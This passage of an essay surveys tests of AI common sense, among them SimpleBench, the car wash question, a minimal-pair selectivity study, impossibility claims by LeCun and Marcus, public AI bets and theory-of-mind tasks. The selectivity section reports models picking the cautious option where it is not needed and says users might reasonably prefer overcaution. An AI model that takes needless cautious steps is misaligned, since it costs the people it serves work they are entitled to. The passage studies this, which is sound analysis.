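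In 2022, Davis and Morgenstern joined Vid Kocijan and two others in declaring the test defeated. They concluded that systems had scored highly without common sense, which they had previously assumed was impossible. Independent evidence against that assumption makes it harder to accuse them of moving the standard, as people did after Deep Blue. Other researchers had found that about one in seven of the standard questions contained the kind of word association that Levesque had tried to exclude. Scores also fell when researchers gave credit only if a system got both sentences of a pair right.

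Scoring by pairs greatly lowers the score of a system that relies on a fixed habit. A system that always picks the first noun gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. Random guessing also gets half the sentences right on average, and a quarter of the pairs.

### Nine people and a crossed-out claim

SimpleBench is a later attempt to find questions that are easy for people and hard for models. It has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%.

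Early in SimpleBench's history, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later led with 76.4%. According to Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records, Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. By September 8, the top scores were 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%.

The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%. Its statement that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out, as are the words "Still Surpasses" in the heading about everyday human reasoning. The opening sentence still describes SimpleBench as a test on which people with a high-school education do better than the best models.

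The human sample is too small to show whether people or the best models do better. Nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all nine were equally good, chance alone would leave a margin of about five percentage points either way, so the true average for people like them could easily be anywhere from 80% to 88%. That range includes both 81.9% and 86.6%.

The standard SimpleBench prompt also gives models some help. It tells them that they always pick the most realistic answer, and it asks most of them to think step by step. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can apply everyday knowledge when reminded than that it would do so without a reminder.

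Relevant facts can be harder to find in pictures than in text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people infer from a scene without thinking about it. One question shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether certain chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so the answer is yes. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. Elorian chose which example to display, so it shows that current models share this failure but not how common such failures are.

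### Should I walk or drive?

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question that became a well-known test of common sense in language models. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" The expected answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the user tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

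Four wrong answers are too few to show how common the error is. Later that week, Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models, requiring each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, five chose "drive" every time, 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did.

The overall success rate was about 20% in both rounds, but the repeated trials showed which successes had been luck. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" the first time, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten trials it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Its correct first answer therefore should not count as a sign of common sense.

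The company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten, and concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5 gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, whereas each person answered only once. The survey shows that people disagreed with each other, and it doesn't show whether any of them would have changed their answer if asked again.

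### Changing a couch into a lamp

A model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it has learned that "drive" is the safe answer to questions like this. The second explanation became more plausible once the question was famous and likely to appear in training data. To tell the two apart, someone can ask the model whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has considered whether the car is needed should now say "walk", while one that has a habit of saying "drive" will still say "drive".

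Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a test from 100 pairs of questions. In one question in each pair, an unstated fact rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit makes that option the right one. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. These are called minimal pairs because only the relevant fact differs. The questions in each pair differed in length by at most two words.

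Five raters from a trained pool of 22 judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They fixed the questions before seeing any model's answers, and reported their main analysis as they had specified it in advance. Ten models then answered every version seven times by choosing between two options.

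Li and colleagues call their main measure selectivity. In the case of the car wash, it is the rate at which a model says "drive" when the car is needed, minus the rate at which it says "drive" when the car is not needed:

*S* = *P*(drive | car needed) − *P*(drive | car not needed)

A model that is always right scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" also scores 0. In the other questions, the cautious option replaces "drive". The last column of the results table is a model's average accuracy on the two versions.

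| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity | Accuracy on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 85.7% |
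| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | 93.3% |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but the comparison favours people. The raters' ratings were also used to choose the test questions, and the rule that four of five raters must agree guaranteed that the raters' selectivity would be at least 0.6. No rater saw both versions of a question, so the raters' selectivity describes the group rather than any one person. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

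### Why ordinary accuracy flattered every model

Most tests of this kind include only questions in which the hidden fact applies, so their scores correspond to the first column of the table. A model can make two kinds of mistake: missing a fact that matters, or acting on one that doesn't apply. The first column reveals only the first kind. It exceeds the accuracy on both versions by half the difference between the two error rates:

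ordinary accuracy − accuracy on both versions = ½ (rate of acting on an absent fact − rate of missing a present one)

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 30.6% of the cases that didn't call for it and failed to choose it in 8.4% of those that did. Half the difference between these error rates is 11.1 percentage points, the largest gap in the study. The smallest was 4.3 points, for DeepSeek R1. None of the ten models erred more often on the cases that called for caution. Ordinary accuracy would have understated the ability of a model that did.

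The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on ordinary accuracy, with a perfect score, but fourth when both versions counted. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious option in both versions.

Selectivity gives the two mistakes equal weight, but a user may not. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes very little, while someone who walks to a garage to have new tyres fitted has to go home for the car. A user could reasonably prefer an overcautious model to one that makes the opposite mistake as often, although excessive caution is weak evidence that the model has noticed which facts matter.

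The original failure persisted. When something had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash, the ten models chose the right option 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of hidden fact. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. The test had only 16 questions of this kind, but this kind was again the hardest for 12 of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested on a larger, less tightly controlled set.

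The researchers also found that a careless marking scheme can count correct answers as mistakes. When they asked GPT-5.4 to mark answers to both versions and told it the hidden fact from the first, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. It made no mistakes when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Walking to the coffee shop

Li and colleagues tested how the need for the car affects a decision by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about walking or driving the same distances to a coffee shop. They used seven models with public parameters, which let them read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the "walk" probability to the "drive" probability, so it is positive when "walk" is more probable.

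The score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for the coffee shop, and was lower by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the car wash score would have stayed below zero and hardly changed with distance.

At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to the coffee shop by about 450 to 1. It also favoured walking to the car wash, but only by about 11 to 1. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings tested, and began to prefer driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

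GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it also favoured walking much less in general, by only about 2.5 to 1 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it made the same kind of calculation as the other models from a different starting point. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but a model whose confidence varies with distance could still have taken into account that the car is needed.

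The method also makes the model answer without writing out any reasoning, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. In Wunderlich's survey, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten trials.

### From 0% to 100% and back

Changing the instructions can matter more than changing the model. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six sets of instructions, asking it 20 times under each set about a car wash 100 metres away. One set used STAR, a method for preparing interview answers, which made the model set out the situation, task, action and result in that order.

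| Instructions | "Drive" in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, with facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Act as an expert adviser and use STAR | 17 |
| The same, with facts about the user and her car | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

Jo attributes the effect of STAR to its second step, in which the model had to state the task. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar. In the three wrong answers, it described the task in terms of the person. The difference between 6 and 17 correct answers is too large to be likely by chance, but chance could easily explain the last two increases in the table, which are of two answers and one answer.

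The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same method on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt of about ten lines, the model was right in all 100 trials. When the method was one part of a prompt of more than 60 lines, written for an interview-coaching app, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

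The long prompt included advice such as "Lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. In one informal test, the model's answer first recommended walking, then recognized that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

These results do not fully support either side. Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the knowledge it needed and could apply it when the instructions made it state the goal. Without that help, it never applied the knowledge in 20 trials, and McCarthy's definition requires a program to draw such conclusions for itself. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is harder to interpret because Jo did not test that model without instructions, and it might have done well anyway.

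Jo also never asked a version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so the method could simply have made the models favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this with their own prompts, which asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, only DeepSeek R1 with the goal broken into steps clearly improved in selectivity, by 0.041.

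A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's ordinary accuracy barely changed, but the model chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often in cases that didn't call for it, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A test containing only questions like the original car wash question would not have shown this decline.

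Stating the missing fact helped more with models that tended to overlook it. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. A clause of similar length about the couch's colour made no difference. So Llama could use the fact when it was stated, but often failed to use it otherwise.

### Is it a fair question?

The car wash question omits the car's location. If the car is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer. People don't usually ask whether to do something impossible, so a listener who takes the question seriously may look for a situation in which walking would make sense. Wunderlich ridicules Claude Opus 4.5 for suggesting that the user walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, and points out that the car is at home, which is the natural assumption but not stated in the question.

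There is some evidence that people find the question less clear than its fame suggests. More than a quarter of the 10,000 participants chose "walk". Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these answers, because if everyone who paid attention chose "drive", 57% of participants must have pressed a button at random.

The car wash scenario also seems to have failed the human checks in the Carnegie Mellon study. Li and colleagues list 15 scenarios that they dropped because raters didn't agree on them well enough, even after a rewrite. One of these has the same code as the car wash scenario in their earlier set. They don't say which version raters disagreed on, and it may have been the one in which the car was not needed.

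But ambiguity does not explain most of the wrong answers. In Wunderlich's survey, the models' answers rarely mentioned that the car might already be there. The reasons given for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Jo's experiment came close to testing the objection directly, because it included the facts that the user was at home and her car was parked in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer was still to walk in 14 of 20 trials.

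A similar question, about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, did pass the checks. At least four of five raters agreed that the owner should drive, but the ten models gave that answer only 46% of the time on average.

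## Claims that AI never will

In 2026 ten models got the question about new tyres wrong more often than not. Someone who adds that language models always will is making an impossibility claim, a claim that no future system of a given kind will be able to do something. Such claims usually contain "never" or "cannot in principle".

The range of systems may be larger versions of today's models, every model of the same design, anything trained only on text, or any computer program, as in Searle's argument. The wider the range, the less the systems that people have tested resemble the ones the claim is about. The speaker therefore needs a reason that covers them all, and it usually takes this form:

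1. Doing X requires Y.
2. No system of this kind can have Y.
3. So no system of this kind will ever do X.

If a system of this kind does X, the conclusion is false, and so is at least one premise, but the success does not show which one. The critic can accept that X does not require Y and still believe that these systems lack Y. Continued failure never proves the conclusion, because a later system might succeed.

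### Chess without general intelligence

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls this in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) and points out that Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers. Its victory over a grandmaster refuted the prediction but didn't show that chess programs had general intelligence.

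The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claims are harder to score. The title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, applies to every computer, but much of his argument was about programs that work by explicit rules. He held that strong chess players see which part of the board matters, rather than finding their moves by following rules or counting through the alternatives, and he doubted that anyone could write this skill down as instructions. In 1965 he wrote scornfully about the chess programs of the day. Two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack, and AI researchers treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting that none would ever play well.

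Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a machine can play superb chess without seeing the board as a person does. Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play. His doubts that expertise can be written down as rules have also held up fairly well. Lenat's staff spent decades entering everyday facts into Cyc by hand, but the systems that now do best on everyday questions learned from examples. Those systems also run on computers, so his argument supports only a claim about hand-written rules, which is much narrower than the book's title.

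### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more specific example in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can tell that the object will move too, but LeCun said that a model trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never gonna learn about this", because the information is "just not present in any text".

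The claim covers any model trained only on text, however large. The reason given for it is weak, because text can carry information without explaining it. A novelist doesn't explain that plates on a trolley move with it. But if a waiter wheels a trolley of plates to a table by the window, the guests there will probably be eating from them a few lines later, and a model has to keep track of the plates to predict this.

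A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave much the same reason for thinking that GPT-3 couldn't describe what happens when someone stirs a drink with a cigarette: nobody had ever written about it. Another reader quoted the model's answer that the ash had made the lemonade more bitter. In another exchange, a reader described a bottle on a crate in a warehouse above a lake, and the model's answer was that the crate was directly below the bottle and the lake was under it too. These are single answers, and neither is about LeCun's table, but by his reasoning the model shouldn't have been able to give answers like these.

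Asking a current model LeCun's question would be a poor test of his claim, because many models have now been trained on images as well as text. The interview also has a public transcript, so at least one text now explains what happens to the object. A better question might be about a cup that hangs from the ceiling on a string and just touches the table. A model that had only memorised the answer to LeCun's question would say that the cup moves with the table.

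LeCun's broader thesis, that text contains too little information about the world to make a machine intelligent, does not depend on the example. He defended it with a calculation in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The calculation shows that children take in a lot of visual data, but it doesn't show that text leaves out anything in particular. Children who are born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn that things on a table move when the table moves, although touch can teach them much of what sight would.

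By 2026 LeCun was making a different claim. He told Gamble that language models are "just never going to get there" on planning and everyday common sense, but he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is the substance of reasoning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence against his claim. He also believes that some machines will eventually match people in every domain, as he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He thinks they will need a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, and a way to search through possible actions for a good plan. He now runs AMI Labs, which is trying to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the companies that sell language models.

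LeCun says that a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no search, and that systems which generate many answers and select the best are no longer pure. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves unclear which systems his claim covers. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a pure language model, its perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against his claim, because those games require planning. If it doesn't count, the claim may be true but doesn't apply to Astra. LeCun would have to classify such systems before seeing their scores, because otherwise he could dismiss any success by saying that the system wasn't pure.

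### Marcus's lists of errors

Gary Marcus has supported his denials with lists of mistakes. In January 2020 he published prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. When asked to continue a sentence about adding one trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave a total of five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Later that year he and Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. It wrote "You are now dead" as the continuation of a story in which someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

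In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), Alexander reran some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it 4.5. He also tried similar questions, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples. He expected such errors to keep disappearing as models got larger, but stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since someone could improve ELIZA in response to every complaint and still have a program without real intelligence.

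In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus reported a flaw that Davis had noticed in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't detect any that only the newer model got wrong. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will miss about 50, and if it is asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a smaller improvement and some answers that had got worse.

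Marcus accepted that some examples had been fixed but said that the general problems had not. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to. The bet could not have settled their disagreement, which was about whether such failures would persist in much larger models.

Marcus thought so because, in his view, language models learn how people use words and lack a model of the world. Alexander asked which reasoning problem they could never solve. He also argued that GPT-3 had about 100 billion parameters, while the brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. If it is anywhere near right, GPT-3's failures are weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. But its improvement over GPT-2 doesn't show that the larger model would succeed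 either, and Alexander said he was close to 50–50 on whether scale could produce world models. Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had wrongly portrayed him as saying the failures prove that statistical AI is a dead end.

Marcus's predictions about a particular model are easier to assess. On Christmas Day 2022, he predicted that GPT-4 would still make stupid errors, state falsehoods fluently and reason unreliably. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) judged that nearly all of this remained true, even of later models. He also wrote there that language models "will never be AGI", though he believes other systems could be.

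His claim that AI is unreliable has held up best. He repeated it in November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, and that month even the best model on *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes answered a version of an easy question incorrectly. His doubts about AI's mathematical reasoning have held up less well, but he had also predicted that trustworthy AI would need explicit reasoning tools, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on one to check each step.

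In the 2025 essay, Marcus repeats an image he adapted from Dreyfus: "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." We know this about ladders because we know how far away the moon is and roughly how long a ladder can be. Nobody has comparable measurements for language models, so the image illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

### Three blocks in the shape of a T

Language models still failed some physical problems in 2026. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026), in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, tested them on BuilderBench, a set of more than 50 tasks in which a model controls a simulated robot arm to build structures from cubes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the hard tasks, even though it had three attempts at each task and wrote itself notes along the way. Agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also failed the hard tasks.

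One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, and a slight nudge tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 centimetres from its centre, while the centres of the upper cubes are only 2 centimetres out. Claude's response described the cubes as unstable, but its plan was to place them the same way again because they might steady each other.

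In another task, two cubes had to stay in mid-air, one above the other, which the arm could do by gripping both at once. Claude suspected an invisible support and planned to test for it, although a cube had already dropped to the ground at that spot on the first attempt.

Ghugare and colleagues think that the models mainly failed to explore. They argue that there are too many possible structures for any system to memorise how to build them all, so a system must learn by interacting with the blocks. But a system that knows basic physics could work out how to build the T without touching a block, so Claude's failure there may be a failure to reason from what it knew.

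The failures fit LeCun's view that language models are bad at predicting the results of actions. But the same models solved easier tasks with up to nine cubes, which counts against his remark to Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of such predictions. The models worked mainly from written coordinates, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

To test a claim that AI will never do something, people can replace "never" with a date and agree on a judge. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement, such as putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox he was holding. A reader named Vitor told the blogger Scott Alexander that this happened because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building AI with human abilities. Alexander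 expected ordinary progress to fix it, and they bet $100 on the result.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available system would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions. Besides the fox, these included a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

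| Date | System | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

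Alexander first claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a hat as a farmer. Raters at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI outputs, rejected the farmer and thought the basketball was more orange than red. Vitor did not concede, and Alexander agreed to wait.

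The standard "correct in every particular" did not say how to read the particulars. Surge AI pointed out that one description left it unclear whether a man or a cat should be wearing a top hat. In 2025 Gwern was willing to call another orange-looking basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three on the pictures he marked. These disagreements matter to anyone forecasting such a bet. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90% in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), but no model won that year.

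Vitor saw another problem soon after making the bet, as he explained in a comment on the newsletter Marcus on AI. Counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy. A system that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of five scenes. He thought it would be wrong to pull out for that reason, because even a sloppy bet helps people state their intuitions in a form that could be proved false and makes it harder to change the criteria later.

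ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, so its win did not depend on this weakness. The result refuted the expectation that AI would remain unable to draw such pictures, but not necessarily Vitor's reason for it. The system may have had something like a world model, or these pictures may not have required one.

After winning, Alexander described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to combine the parts of a scene as described. The terms had required AI to get only three scenes out of five right, and he reported that ChatGPT 4o made mistakes when he gave it a more complicated description. He therefore claimed more than the bet had tested, which is as misleading as a skeptic narrowing a denial after losing a bet on it.

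### Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage set out a broader bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI completes the other seven tasks, Brundage still needs at least one of these three.

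Under the terms of the bet, ten completely separate systems would not count. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. A panel that both accept will decide the outcome, which may take months.

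They still had to clarify two tasks. They specified that biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof challenge, they limited it to papers that build on results already in formal libraries. A system must translate 20 out of 20 such papers, which is still demanding, since a system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time.

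Other phrases are still open to interpretation. If the Riemann proof counts as a scientific discovery, the panel will have to decide whether Alpöge's months of guidance were "little" human involvement. Some bets replace such phrases with numbers, though nobody has found a similar measure for whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, for example, defines a robot's "comparable speed" at unloading a dishwasher as less than 120% of the average human time.

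Both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Seven successes would be weaker evidence against it, because people have general intelligence, yet hardly any of them could write a prize-winning screenplay.

### When it is fair to change the test

A critic who changes a test after a machine passes it may have found a flaw in the test or may be protecting a conclusion. Four questions help to tell these apart:

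- Can the critic describe a way to pass without the ability, and check whether the machine used it?
- Would the critic raise the same objection if a person had passed, or if the machine had failed?
- Does the critic withdraw the earlier claim that passing required the ability, as Davis and Morgenstern did with Winograd schemas?
- Does the critic say in advance what result on the new test would count as success?

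Marcus's response to the image bet does well on the first question. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he accepted that Alexander had won but pointed out that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained systems on them. Seeing the descriptions in advance would undermine the test whoever took it, and testing with new descriptions can show whether that happened. Marcus had not treated the original five as decisive, so he had no claim to withdraw.

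Marcus tried some new scenes, which was a fair change to the test. ChatGPT 4o failed four times to draw a line of five characters that included a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It may have done better on the scenes in the bet because it had memorised their descriptions, but the new scene was also stranger and more complicated, which could explain the failures. Marcus also reported that the system correctly drew another new scene, in which a scientist at a nightclub carries a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee. That scene was about as complicated as the original ones, so the success suggests that memory alone did not explain the win.

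He also predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Image generators have improved since then. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as one of his examples in 2022. A single picture can't show how often the system gets such images right.

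His 2022 reply to Alexander does worse on these criteria. The objection about retesting only failed questions was fair. But Marcus also said that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers" and would still lack a genuine causal model of the world. He had used howlers as evidence that earlier models lacked one, so a large enough drop in their number should have been some evidence that a later model had one. He wrote that the goalposts were in a book he and Davis had published in 2019, but he didn't specify in the reply what score would meet them, which protects his conclusion from contrary evidence even if it is true.

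Marcus later dealt with this problem by specifying tasks and a date in his bet with Brundage, and in 2026 he gave GPT-6 Astra some credit for building symbolic models of the world.

If systems come to pass BuilderBench by memorising solutions, Ghugare and colleagues expect to write new tasks that those systems will fail. They would count it as real progress if a system learned to build any given structure while working on it. Whether the new tasks are fair will depend on how the researchers show that a system memorised its solutions. If their only evidence is that it passed, they will be changing the test to protect their conclusion.

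## Turning a denial into a test

If a critic writes a harder test after every pass, or a defender blames every failure on the test, no result can settle their disagreement. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what to test and which results would change their minds. The denial "chatbots do not understand that people can hold false beliefs" is a good example to try, because psychologists have tested children for this ability since 1983 and researchers have given many versions of the same tests to language models.

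### Specifying the claim

Chen and colleagues propose five steps for judging a claim about what a system understands:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify what it is supposed to understand.
3. Say what understanding depends on, such as abilities or internal structure, and whether it also requires a certain history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits the claim, and narrow the claim if the evidence covers less.
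5. Give a verdict.

"Chatbots" is too broad for the first step. A chatbot app may send each question to one of several models, or let a model search the web, so two people who type the same question into the same app may be testing different systems. Suppose the parties choose one dated version of one model, which is allowed to write out its reasoning but has no other help.

People can be wrong about where their keys are, why a colleague left or what someone else believes. The parties could start with simple cases, in which someone is wrong about where an object is or what a container holds because they missed a change or read a misleading label.

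For the third step, they could agree that the model understands such beliefs if it can work out what a person has had the chance to learn and use this to predict what that person will say or do. This defines understanding as an ability. Without this agreement, they might accept the same results and still disagree, as Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode did about falling objects.

The fourth step is to limit the verdict to what was tested. Good results on short stories about bags and boxes would be evidence that the model understands beliefs of that kind, but would not show whether it understands why a friend is upset.

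An experimenter also needs a prediction, controls that rule out other explanations, a success rate, and results that would make each side concede. Both sides should settle these before they see any answers. Nguyen observes that successful results in AI usually come from exploration and rarely from confirming a prediction. Exploration is good for finding where a model fails, but anyone who searches enough results will find a story that supports their side.

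### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

In a typical test story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then has to complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what is in the bag. The right answer is "chocolate", because Sam knows only what the label says.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 tasks, half of them like this one. In the other half, someone changes something while the main character is away, such as moving a cat from a basket to a box. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories.

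A model could answer correctly about Sam without considering what she knows, so each task also had control versions. The table shows how five simple strategies would do on some of these versions. The bag contains popcorn in every version except the reversed one, which swaps the contents and the label.

| Strategy | Original story | Reversed | Sam looks inside | Label is correct | Cousin tells Sam the truth |
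|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "chocolate" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Repeat the label | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Assume that Sam is wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Say what is in the bag | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Work out what Sam could have learned | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

To solve a task, a model had to answer two questions correctly about each of eight versions. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, had solved 90% of the tasks in their original form. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at reviewers' request, and to 20% when it also had to pass the versions in which the character's belief was true. Much of its early success must have come from something other than working out what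 the characters knew.

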